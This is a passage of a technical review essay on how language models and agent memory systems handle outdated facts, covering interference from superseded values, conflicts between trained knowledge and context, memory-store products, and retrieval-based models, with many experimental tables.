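### Newer models and a harder kind of log

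Guo and colleagues used a cleaner control for length. For each prompt in which one item changes repeatedly, they made another of about the same length in which the earlier values belong to other items or give way to neutral text. They also asked for only one value at a time. In one test, an identifier such as a delivery route had 256 old values before the current one, and a later message mentioned an old value again while marking it as obsolete. Each model answered 36 such questions:

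| Model | Current value | Old value | Correct when the item never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, brief reasoning | 0 | 32 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, brief reasoning | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 | 36 |

GPT-4o answered every question correctly when the old values were removed, so interference clearly caused its failures. One sentence of reasoning made almost no difference to its results. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned at greater length, had no trouble. GPT-5's perfect score casts further doubt on its result in Chattaraj and Raj's test, where it scored only about half the maximum on latest values, although that test asked for 46 values at once.

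Four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also did well when they had to act on updated information. They had to book venues or schedule sessions after the requirements had changed several times, and each model chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. In the remaining cases the reply was unreadable, missing or cut off, and no readable answer was based on an outdated requirement.

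Reasoning models did fail on a different kind of log. Guo and colleagues described a warehouse with 16 slots, each holding a parcel, and listed 2,048 operations, most of which move parcels between two, three or four slots. Operations that were aborted or took place in a test environment don't count. Half of the logs described software builds instead, with the same rules. When asked which parcel was now in a given slot, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Opus named a parcel that had been in the slot earlier in 13 cases and reached its output limit in the other 9. When the prompt listed the final contents of the slots, both models answered all 40 questions correctly.

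The warehouse log is harder than the blood-pressure log because no line states which parcel is now in slot S01. The model has to work it out through hundreds of dependent steps, and one mistake produces a wrong parcel, usually one that was in the slot earlier. The errors therefore look like interference but may well be mistakes in the calculation. In four pilot cases, GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly every time when an accurate list of the contents was inserted before the last 512 operations.

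The models had no tools in this test, though they could use up to 128,000 tokens of reasoning. A short program could replay the log exactly, and finding the last blood-pressure reading would take only a few lines of code. Current coding agents can write such programs, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would do if it could run code and realised that it should. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 also have successors now, so an obvious next experiment would be to give newer models the same logs with and without a programming environment.

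### Remedies for interference

A model that gives an old value usually still holds the current one internally. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the final-layer vectors of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When these models gave an old value, the classifier still assigned the current value a probability of 82 to 85% on average. In Qwen, old values also received a larger share of attention when the answer was wrong than when it was right. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, switching off the attention heads that favoured old values corrected 38% of errors, while switching off randomly chosen heads corrected 9%.

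They then tried redirecting attention while the model answers. A program finds the current and old values in the conversation, and the model's attention scores go up at the first and down at the others. The simpler alternative is to have the program add a reminder of the current value just before the question. These are the percentages of correct answers about a user's preferences:

| Model | No help | Redirected attention | Reminder |
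|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16 | 95 | 99 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 81 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 89 | 65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47 | 92 | 83 |

Both remedies depend on a program that has already identified the right value, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such a program could answer the question itself. Redirecting attention also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. The low scores without either remedy are partly due to ambiguous conversations, in which the user mentions an old preference again shortly before the question. When the user said that this preference was an earlier choice, accuracy on such conversations rose from 12% to 63% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 80% to 99% for GPT-4o.

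Xie proposes adding a small network, SleepGate, to the transformer to make an update work more like an overwrite. SleepGate detects saved entries that a later one appears to replace and lowers their attention scores almost to zero. A model with SleepGate gave the latest value 99.5% of the time after 5 updates and 97% after 10. However, the model had only 793,000 parameters, and without SleepGate it scored below 18% on a task that ordinary chat models do easily with so few updates. The idea is promising but needs testing on a model that can already do the task.

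Removing old values before the model sees them is simpler still, and even one old value can lower accuracy. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) reports a test with 130 questions about current values. When the context contained only the current value, the model was 95.4% accurate and gave the old value 0.8% of the time. When the context read "was A; is now B", accuracy fell to 84.6% and the model gave the old value 14.6% of the time. A profile that records Duarte's move from Halden Marine to Corvo Energy may therefore be worse than one that lists only Corvo Energy, unless somebody needs the history.

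### When the weights contradict the context

An outdated value can also come from the weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned during training that Argentina are the men's football world champions. Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, so a prompt reporting this result contradicts the model's training. The two sources of error can also combine. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an obsolete statement harmed the answers of two Qwen models more than an unrelated statement of the same length. Many of the obsolete values in that test matched common knowledge while the updates contradicted it, so the weights may have reinforced the old value.

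Current commercial models usually follow the context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a sentence with a false answer before each of 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. This was a fairly easy test, because the models had answered only 46 to 62% of the questions correctly without the sentence, so there was often no correct answer to override. But they gave the false answer almost as often when the question was about one of the most popular subjects.

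The models switched to the value in the context less often when they had already given an answer. When Claude and GPT-5.5 first answered from their weights and then received the contradicting sentence in the next message, they switched 85% and 84% of the time, respectively. For popular subjects, both switched about 71% of the time. A chat assistant that says Duarte works at Halden Marine before looking her up could realistically keep that answer even if the lookup contradicts it.

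Instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments, unlike in Wang and Sun's. All five models followed the document essentially every time when told to use nothing else. When told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the three commercial models followed it only 6 to 12% of the time, while the open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 still followed it 51% and 71% of the time. The results probably differ from Wang and Sun's because a model told to "use the document" has to distinguish two sources, whereas a model told to "forget the previous updates" has to separate near-identical lines within one source.

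Open models that people run themselves are less predictable. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. Rephrasing the question changed how often a model did so by up to 95 percentage points. Every model was more likely to follow the context when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the single false sentence. It is sensible to ignore the claim about London, so these results may understate how readily the models would accept a plausible update.

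Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found that whether a model relies on its context or its weights corresponds to a single direction in its internal vectors. Shifting the vectors along this direction changed which source the model favoured. A direction found using simple factual conflicts also worked on tasks involving retrieved documents and memory, so developers with access to the weights may be able to adjust this preference directly.

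Whether context changes a model's answer also depends on the kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes experiments in which context shifted models' answers most for facts that never change and least for facts that change often. This is a problem for memory systems that supply updates through the context, because facts that change often are the ones that need updating. How often a fact changes predicted resistance to context better than the popularity of its subject did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but nearly all of those facts were stable ones, such as who directed a film, so most of the edits had nothing to do with the fact being tested.

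Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject the context. In a collection of real documents retrieved to check claims, contradictions with the model's knowledge were rare, and models rejected the context less often. The risk of rejection is even smaller for Duarte, because a model trained on little text about her has little knowledge that could contradict the directory.

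A model that readily accepts updates will also accept mistakes. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic documents supporting wrong answers to questions on health, economics and psychology that five recent models had reliably answered correctly. The models adopted the wrong answer in most cases. In the multiple-choice tests, which also included two older sets of questions, only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer shown to the user. If a clerk enters the wrong employer for Duarte, the model will probably repeat it without comment, even if its weights contain the right one.

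## Keeping an external store up to date

Today's models usually repeat what is in their context, so the remedy works only if the store keeps each value up to date (premise 6). The firm's directory can do this because each employer entry is keyed by a person's identifier and the attribute "employer".

Many long-term memory stores for AI agents have no such key. When a user mentions Duarte's new job, a language model extracts a sentence such as "Ines Duarte works at Corvo Energy", and the software turns it into a vector and adds it to a collection. The collection still contains "Ines Duarte works at Halden Marine" from last year, and nothing in it records that the two sentences describe the same fact. A question about her employer matches the two sentences about equally well, so a similarity search may return either first.

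*MoM* (2026), a paper on agent memory, lists three conditions that conventional databases rely on and agents don't meet: a fixed schema, a program that writes updates correctly, and a reader that can scan the whole store. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) compares five kinds of database and five families of agent memory on four capabilities that a well-governed memory needs, and finds that none of the ten has all four.

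### One cyclist, two teams

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often such a search returns a stale value. In the paper's opening example, an agent stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A user then asks which team Sagan rides for now. The test used 468 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's teams, employers and political offices. Murshed added them to the store in chronological order as short statements, each with its year as metadata.

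Plain similarity search put a stale value first for 53.0% of the questions. A simple fix is to move the more recent of the two most similar statements to the top, which put the current value first 92.5% of the time. But for the 45 facts with three or more versions, it succeeded only 53.3% of the time, because the top two results often don't include the latest version.

Reranking also leaves the old statement in the results, where it can interfere with the current one. Murshed gave the top five results, without their dates, to two models. Although reranking had improved the ranking by 46 points, it lowered the answer accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B from 55.8% to 32.9% and raised that of the larger GLM-4.6 only from 61.1% to 67.7%.

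In the cleanest comparison, two policies ranked the same statement first for every question, and that statement was current 98.9% of the time. One policy kept all the old versions in the store, and the other removed them. Qwen answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with the old versions present and 98.3% without them. GLM answered 68.4% correctly with them and 97.9% without them.

These gaps are weaker evidence about the models' reading ability than they seem, because without dates, only the order of the list could suggest which statement about Sagan was newer. Qwen tended to choose the last statement, which was usually an old version because the list began with the best match. When Murshed reversed the list, Qwen's accuracy with reranking rose from 32.9% to 70.3%. When each statement included its year, the difference between the two policies disappeared for Qwen and shrank to 1.5 points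 for GLM. A stronger model could hardly do well on undated statements either, unless its weights already contained the answer. If a store has reliable dates, the software should send them to the model with the facts.

### Deciding whether two statements describe one fact

To remove old versions of a fact, the software has to decide whether a new statement describes a fact already in the store. Many vector stores merge two statements if their vectors are similar enough. Another method searches each statement for a name from a list of known subjects. When every statement gave the subject's full name, this method ranked the current value first for 97.2% of questions, compared with 97.9% for a store that received the true key of every fact.

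People rarely repeat full names, though. Murshed therefore shortened the names after the first mention, so that the politician Marcelo Ebrard became "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". Exact matching then failed to connect most new statements with the old ones. Approximate matching, which compares three-letter sequences, did much better because "Ebrard" shares most of its sequences with part of the full name. These are the percentages of questions for which the current value came first:

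| How the software matches statements | Full names | Shortened names |
|---|---|---|
| Similar vectors | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| Exact names | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Approximate names, on writing | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| Approximate names, on writing and querying | 98.9 | 83.1 |
| Table of known short forms, on writing and querying | 99.4 | 91.2 |
| True key supplied, on writing | 97.9 | 82.7 |

Matching names in the question as well as in the stored statements reduced the share of questions for which the search returned the wrong fact from 16.7% to 4.7%, with no calls to a language model. Even after the store has correctly replaced Ebrard's old office with the statement "Ebrard now occupies the office of Y", a similarity search for "Marcelo Ebrard" may miss it because the wording is so different. If the software also runs its name matcher on the question, it can go straight to the right record. Matching names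 only in the question would find the right record but leave its old versions in the context.

The test favored this method because every question used the full name and the list of names contained only the test's subjects. When Murshed expanded the list to 2,995 names, the method went from scoring as well as the true key to scoring about 20 points lower. Approximate matching also can't connect the nickname "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, but a table of aliases can.

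More importantly, the 468 facts concerned 467 different subjects, so the subject of a statement was almost enough to identify the fact it described. A store about Duarte would contain her employer, job title and home address. If it merged every statement that named her, a new address could replace her employer. The software must also recognise the attribute, which people can describe in many ways. *MoM* gives the example of "5K PB" and "personal best over 5 km". Its system matches such descriptions by their vectors, confirms the match with a second check, and links each new value to the one it replaces. The rate of stale answers fell from 19.4% to 10.9% when the system used these links to leave out superseded conversation turns.

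GLM-4.6 did poorly at this kind of decision, although a language model seems well suited to it. Murshed showed it each new statement with the four most similar stored ones and asked which, if any, described the same fact. The current value came first for 84.6% of questions with full names and 45.9% with shortened ones. The model rarely merged different facts, but it often failed to merge statements about the same one. It had no list of names to work from, so the result doesn't show that using three-letter sequences works better than a language model with the same information. The test also didn't include any of the strongest current models.

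### Late reports and validity dates

If a colleague uploads last year's contact list after Duarte has changed jobs, a store that always keeps whichever value arrived last will change her employer back to Halden Marine. Murshed simulated this by making an old report arrive last for a quarter of the facts. With exact name matching, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. The store then held only the wrong value, with no other version to compare it with. A rule that replaces a value only if the new statement has a later date prevented the damage completely, but it failed when the dates were scrambled.

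Database designers deal with this by recording two kinds of time. Valid time is the period during which a fact is true in the world, and transaction time is the period during which the database holds it. If Duarte moved on 3 March and the firm recorded the move on 10 March, the two dates explain why someone still wrote to her at Halden Marine on 5 March. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing both for agents that run for weeks or must keep an audit trail. The SQL standard has supported queries on both kinds of time since 2011, but *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) notes that few applications use them.

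Zep, a company that sells memory software for agents, stores when a fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the software recorded it and when the software marked it as invalid. This helps with facts that arrive out of order. In an example from Zep's blog, a user says "I divorced Jane last month" and then "I married Jane in August 2005". If the software went by order of arrival, it would record the user as married now. The dates in the sentences show that the marriage came before the divorce.

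Someone still has to work out those dates from the text, which can be difficult. "Duarte will join Corvo Energy in March" describes both a plan that exists today and a job that starts later. A database can store either date, but which one is needed depends on the question asked later. Zep's *More accurate fact validity dates*, a note about a software update, explains that the software now treats facts about future plans as valid from the moment the user states them, whereas it used to give them a future date. The software also no longer marks a fact as invalid because a soft deadline has passed.

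### How deployed memory products behave

Murshed also tested three products on 150 of the facts: Mem0, LangMem and Graphiti, the open-source engine behind Zep. A fourth system, ERASE, was a reconstruction from a published description. Qwen2.5 14B answered the questions from each system's top five results, without seeing any dates. The model named in brackets is the one that managed the memory, where the test used more than one. These are the percentages of correct answers:

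| System | What it does with a new statement | Full names | Shortened names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | Adds it | 57.3 | 42.7 |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | Adds the facts a model extracts | 62.7 | 58.0 |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | Adds, updates or deletes | 72.0 | 50.0 |
| Graphiti, default search | Marks old facts invalid | 59.3 | 43.3 |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | Marks old facts invalid | 89.3 | 77.3 |
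| LangMem (Qwen2.5 14B) | Adds it and rewrites similar memories | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| LangMem (GLM-4.6) | Adds it and rewrites similar memories | 61.3 | 41.3 |
| ERASE (GLM-4.6) | Keeps, rewrites or deletes nearby facts | 98.0 | 81.3 |
| Approximate names, on writing and querying | Replaces the old version | 100 | 92.0 |

Older versions of Mem0 asked a language model whether each new fact should update or delete an existing one. The current version only adds facts. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) argues that the old procedure sometimes destroyed useful information. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, for instance, the system needs both cities to interpret "your old neighborhood". This is a good reason to keep old facts, but the search must then find the current one among them. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories, Mem0 reports that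 its score on updated facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6 with the new version. On BEAM, which uses much longer histories, the new version scored only 35.7 on resolving contradictions at one of the two lengths tested, its lowest category there, and 32.5 at the other, its fourth-lowest.

In the test above, the newer Mem0 turned 329 statements into 857 memories. It did worse than the older version when names were given in full but better when they were shortened. Performance changed less than one might expect from the switch to only adding memories. Murshed tested the open-source package, and Mem0 says its paid platform has further optimisations. But according to Mem0's documentation, the platform uses information about time only for ranking and doesn't return it in extra fields, which makes it harder for a developer to show the model when each fact was valid.

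Graphiti, by contrast, marked old facts as invalid 157 times for 179 replacements, but its default search ignored the marks and often ranked an invalid fact above a valid one. Putting the valid facts first raised accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3% without changing the store. According to Zep's website, outdated facts are "preserved as history, removed from current state". The marks did make that distinction in this test, but the search results still included outdated facts. Developers can avoid the problem by using the optional date filters listed in Zep's search documentation or by printing a date range beside each fact, as another Zep guide explains.

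LangMem did worse with the larger model. GLM-4.6 combined separate statements into career histories, so the first memory retrieved often named several teams or employers. It also added information from its own weights, including Sagan's years at TotalEnergies, which no statement in the test had mentioned. Some of the resulting answers may have been correct today but marked wrong because the answer key ends in 2020, so the 61.3% score probably understates how useful the memories were. The additions are still a serious fault for anyone who wants an external store with traceable sources, because information from the model's weights now looks the same as recorded fact.

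ERASE did best of the four when GLM-4.6 managed it. With the smaller Qwen model, its accuracy was 86.7%, because Qwen also deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of the facts, no version remained in the results.

According to Bronsdon's *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced "dreaming" in 2026, a background process that reviews and rewrites an agent's memories between sessions. However, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which memories that a model kept rewriting helped at first but eventually became worse than having no memory.

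### When memory is worse than no memory

Bronsdon reports that once facts had changed, an agent that only added memories scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The figures come from *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) and are correct, but the experiment did not involve a language model. A simple program had to choose the right tool for each simulated task in a series, and its memory recorded which tools had worked before. Partway through, the researchers changed which tool was right, and the program kept following its old records.

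The two scores also cover only the phase after this reversal. Before it, the append-only memory did well. TEPA, the researchers' own system, withdraws a memory after enough recent results contradict it, and it scored 0.95 after the reversal. A memory that overwrites each value with the latest one did no better than the append-only version, because it stored a tool only after a success, and a program that keeps choosing the wrong tool has no success to store.

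Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when an append-only memory does harm. If the search returns a stale value with probability $\xi$ and the agent follows it with probability $\eta$, the memory is worse than none when

$$\xi\,\eta > b$$

where $b$ is the benefit from memories that are still correct. In the reversal phase, nearly all the relevant memories were wrong, so $b$ was small. An assistant that remembers hundreds of facts about a user, a few of them stale, is in a much better position.

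The researchers did use a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in a separate test with facts stated in text. The append-only memory scored 58.3%, while overwriting and TEPA both scored 89.0%. This is better evidence for a case like Duarte's, although the test didn't include a model without memory. Accuracy would be a poor guide to that comparison anyway, because it counts admitting ignorance and acting on an outdated fact as equally wrong. An assistant without a memory would probably admit that it doesn't know where Duarte works, whereas one with a stale memory could send her contract to Halden Marine.

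### New information that does not mention the old

The tests described so far mostly state the new value outright, or at least produce a clear failure. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which new information makes an old memory invalid without referring to it. In one, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, they mention breaking a leg while playing basketball. An assistant should then stop suggesting bike routes, at least for a while.

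In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. Each scenario comes with three kinds of question:

- a direct question about the old belief, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a request that assumes the old belief, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day;
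- an ordinary request that should take the change into account, such as a commuting plan for this week.

The best of the existing models and memory systems was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an overall score of 55.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%, and five memory systems running on the much older GPT-4o mini scored between 5.1% and 17.8%. The table compares Gemini with CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, which also ran on GPT-4o mini:

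| Question | Gemini, same attribute | Gemini, related attribute | CUPMem, same attribute | CUPMem, related attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Request that assumes the old belief | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini could usually tell that the old belief was out of date when asked directly, but it seldom objected when a request relied on that belief. Some of those low scores may reflect reasonable behaviour. If a user who broke a leg months ago now asks for help with the bike they ride every day, the request is the newest evidence, and the leg may have healed. Other cases are also debatable. When a user who had settled in Portland later mentions a scorpion in their boot and relentless dry heat, the benchmark counts this as a move, although the user could be on holiday.

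CUPMem revises old memories when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question:

1. A model extracts possible changes from the new conversation, such as a leg injury.
2. The software searches for memories about the same attribute and about others that the change could affect, such as exercise and commuting.
3. A model decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown.
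4. When the user asks a question, the system answers from the active memories and doesn't accept a premise that it has already marked as stale.

This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The paper's analysis of LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems, helps explain why revising old entries when new information is written is so effective. LightMem retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions and requests that assumed the old belief. But when that information first arrived, LightMem judged that only 3.3% of the conflicting old entries it found needed updating, so most of them stayed in the store alongside the new ones.

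More recent results are much higher, so the ability to notice such conflicts is evidently improving fast. *TRACE* (2026) divides the harder half of the scenarios into three groups and reports overall scores of about 90% on two of them with a Gemini model. On requests that assumed the old belief, it scored over 90% in both groups, compared with 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone on the whole harder half.

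An agent may retrieve an updated value and still not act on it. In one set of tests with tool-using agents, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found 55 episodes in which the latest value was among the memories the agent had retrieved, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

### Following the consequences of a change

Duarte's move also affects other entries, such as her work email address and a meeting planned at Halden Marine's office. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, call the process of tracing such effects cascading invalidation. Their system stores memories in a graph whose links record which memories support or feed into others. When an agent planning a trip learns that Hotel X is sold out on 10 January, the system marks the agent's earlier note about the hotel "superseded". It marks a claim based on that note "needs verification" and a decision that used the claim "historical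 only". Memories with no link to the note stay "active", even if they are about similar hotels.

In a test with 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. Nearly all of the advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Without that step, the system got half of those questions wrong. Without the cascade, it made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$). The test probably understated the cascade's benefit, because each case had only six old memories and up to five entries fitted in the context, so the model nearly always saw the new information anyway.

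Wang and colleagues trace the cascade to truth maintenance systems, programs from the late 1970s that withdrew a conclusion when one of its premises failed, and to databases that recompute saved results when the underlying data changes. Unlike a collection of sentences, those systems had a reliable record of which facts depended on which. In the PACMI test, the benchmark's annotations supplied these links. The experiment didn't test the harder problem of extracting them accurately from ordinary conversations with a model.

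### What database methods can take over

A database would solve the cyclist problem if each statement had the right key. A constraint allowing one current team per rider would prevent both of Sagan's teams from being listed as current. Validity dates would stop an old contact list from undoing Duarte's move. The software can enforce these rules reliably, but a person or a model must first identify the subject, attribute and date of each statement.

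Duarte's move may change her employer, email address and manager at once. A transaction applies either all of these changes or none, so no query can find the new employer beside the old email address, and two agents that update her record at the same time can't leave it half changed. But a transaction would also have carried out Qwen's mistaken deletions in the ERASE test, so marking an old version as invalid is safer than deleting it. Murshed found that, with accurate name matching, marking gave the same accuracy as overwriting and took about twice the space. It also lets someone reverse a bad decision and preserves answers about the past. In the PACMI test, a system that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of historical questions correctly.

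For a firm's directory, a model could fill in a form with a person's identifier, an attribute, a value and a start date, and leave the rest to the database. Personal assistants have a harder task because no designer can list every attribute in advance, and few schemas would link a basketball injury to a bike route. Even the directory will receive some incomplete messages. "Friday is Ines's last day at Halden Marine" is enough to end the old entry on Friday, but it doesn't include a new employer. The entry from Saturday should be "unknown", and the assistant should ask whether she has a new employer.

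## How well external stores replace memorised facts

A firm with an up-to-date directory could have its model look up every employer, and might then manage with a smaller model that has memorised very little. Whether this works depends partly on the comparison. Researchers test the same model with and without a store, a small model with a store against a larger one without, and models trained from the start to look facts up in a store instead of memorising them. Readers can easily mistake a good result in one comparison for evidence about another.

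Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, report results for all three on the same question sets. TriviaQA contains general trivia. Their PopQA questions concern subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 deliberately difficult questions, and T-REx asks a model to complete factual statements. Co-LMLM is a model trained to leave facts to a store, and its twin has the same design and training text but memorises facts in the ordinary way. SmolLM2 is a family of small open models that had much more training text. These are the percentages of correct answers:

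| Model | Store | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | None | 25.4 | 22.7 | 1.4 | 45.8 |
| SmolLM2 360M | Retrieved passages | 52.2 | 36.9 | 17.9 | 86.7 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | None | 45.1 | 24.0 | 2.1 | 57.2 |
| Twin 360M | None | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Twin 360M | Retrieved passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM 360M | Its own store | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
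| Co-LMLM 360M | Switched off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM 360M | Its own store and retrieved passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

### The same model with and without search

For the rows with retrieved passages, software searched Wikipedia with BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The software then added the four highest-ranked passages to the context. These passages doubled SmolLM2's score on TriviaQA and raised its score on SimpleQA Verified from almost nothing to 17.9%. The jump on T-REx is probably less impressive than it looks, because many of its statements read like sentences from Wikipedia and a keyword search may well find the sentence itself.

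Retrieved passages can also make answers worse. *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) used BM25 to retrieve passages for Mistral 7B, a much larger model. Its average exact-match score on three sets of general questions fell from 30.0% to 24.5%. The F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, also fell, from 38.5% to 31.9%, so strict matching doesn't explain the drop. Exact-match scores on PopQA and on questions that combine several facts rose by less than a point. On the general questions, the passages did make the correct answers slightly more probable, but as Han and colleagues point out, a model also has to produce its own wording and stop at the right point.

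A store can help even if the model was trained on everything in it. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch. They gave the larger ones passages either from their own training text or from similar text they had never seen. The passages from the training text produced 72 to 92% of the gain from the unseen ones. Training on a passage is evidently a poor substitute for having it in the context. Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often can't produce facts they have stored may partly explain this, although models this small probably never stored most of the facts.

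Frontier models score much higher without search. Search doubled SmolLM2's score on TriviaQA, but it could not double Claude Fable 5.1's score on AA-Omniscience, which is already 68%. Search should help most with questions about people like Ines Duarte, whom the training text hardly mentions, and about anything that changed after training.

### A small model with a store against a larger one without

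The 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 with retrieved passages beat the 1.7-billion-parameter version without them on all four question sets. RETRO, a 2022 model by Borgeaud and colleagues, is an early example of the same effect. It finds stored passages similar to the text so far and feeds them into the network through additional attention. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, a large external store let RETRO match larger models that relied on their parameters.

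Co-LMLM scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, in line with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. But the leaderboard measures what models recall from their weights, so this compares a small model that can use Wikipedia with large models that can't. It gives no reason to think the small model would win if the large models could search too. Co-LMLM's special training isn't the main cause of its score, since the ordinary SmolLM2 of the same size reached 17.9% with retrieved passages.

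The model and its store together also take up more space than the parameter count suggests. Co-LMLM's Wikipedia store has about 240 million entries. At 240 bytes per compressed vector, the vectors alone take up about 58 gigabytes, compared with 0.7 gigabytes for the model's weights and 3.4 gigabytes for those of the larger SmolLM2. The store does save computation, because a model uses all its weights for every token, while software searches only a small part of the store, and only when the model generates a query.

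Singh and colleagues measured how the benefit changes with the size of the store. For a model with $n$ billion parameters, $t$ tokens of training text per parameter and a store of $r$ billion tokens, they estimated that the store reduces the prediction loss on correct answers by

$$\frac{c\,\log(1+\eta r)}{n^{\delta}\,t^{\zeta}}$$

with constants $c$, $\eta$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ that they fitted separately for each benchmark. On seven of nine benchmarks, the store helped less as models grew or had more training text per parameter. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions showed the opposite pattern, with larger and better-trained models gaining more. A passage can make the right answer much more probable for a small model and still leave a wrong one ahead of it.

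A store with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain, and making it up to 20 times as large added little. However, many of the benchmarks test school science, common sense and general knowledge, and even a small random sample of the web contains plenty of passages relevant to these. Such a sample would include a fact about one particular person, such as Duarte's employer, only by luck, so the results don't show that a model with a billion parameters needs only a billion tokens of reference text.

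Feldman and colleagues' results show that a store's coverage matters more than its size. They enlarged Co-LMLM's store from 240 million Wikipedia entries to 2.2 billion entries that also covered other web pages. The model then predicted ordinary web pages much better, but simple encyclopedia articles no better.

### Training a model to leave facts to the store

An ordinary language model connected to an external store has still spent some of its training memorising facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, using a design later renamed the limited memory language model (LMLM).

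1. A language model goes through the training text and inserts a lookup before each specific fact, here with the entity "Napoleon" and the relation "birth date", followed by the value that the lookup returns.
2. These facts, 54.6 million in all, also become the database.
3. The new model trains on the text with its lookups, but the training loss skips the returned values. Training therefore rewards the model for asking for the date and copying it into the sentence, not for knowing it in advance.
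4. When someone uses the model, it writes a lookup in the middle of a sentence. Software finds the closest entry and inserts its value, and the model continues.

Zhao and colleagues had the models write biographies and measured what share of the claims a reference source supported. An LMLM with 382 million parameters scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. This is a large improvement, but about two thirds of the LMLM's claims still lacked support. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large as the LMLM, scored 34.0%.

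Written lookups restrict what a model can ask, because every fact has to fit an entity and a relation. Co-LMLM uses a vector instead:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro marks the facts in 60,000 documents and writes a question for each. Two smaller models learn from these examples and process the rest of the training text.
2. Co-LMLM trains on this text, which has a special marker before each fact. If $M$ is the set of positions occupied by facts, the loss is

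$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$$

3. The first term teaches the model to predict everything except the facts. The second, a contrastive loss, teaches it to search. It pulls the model's vector at a marker towards its vector for the matching question and pushes it away from those for other questions.
4. The trained model reads the text again. Software saves the vector at each marker as a key, with the marked words as its value.
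5. When the model later produces a marker, software finds the saved key nearest to the current vector and inserts that entry's text before the model continues.

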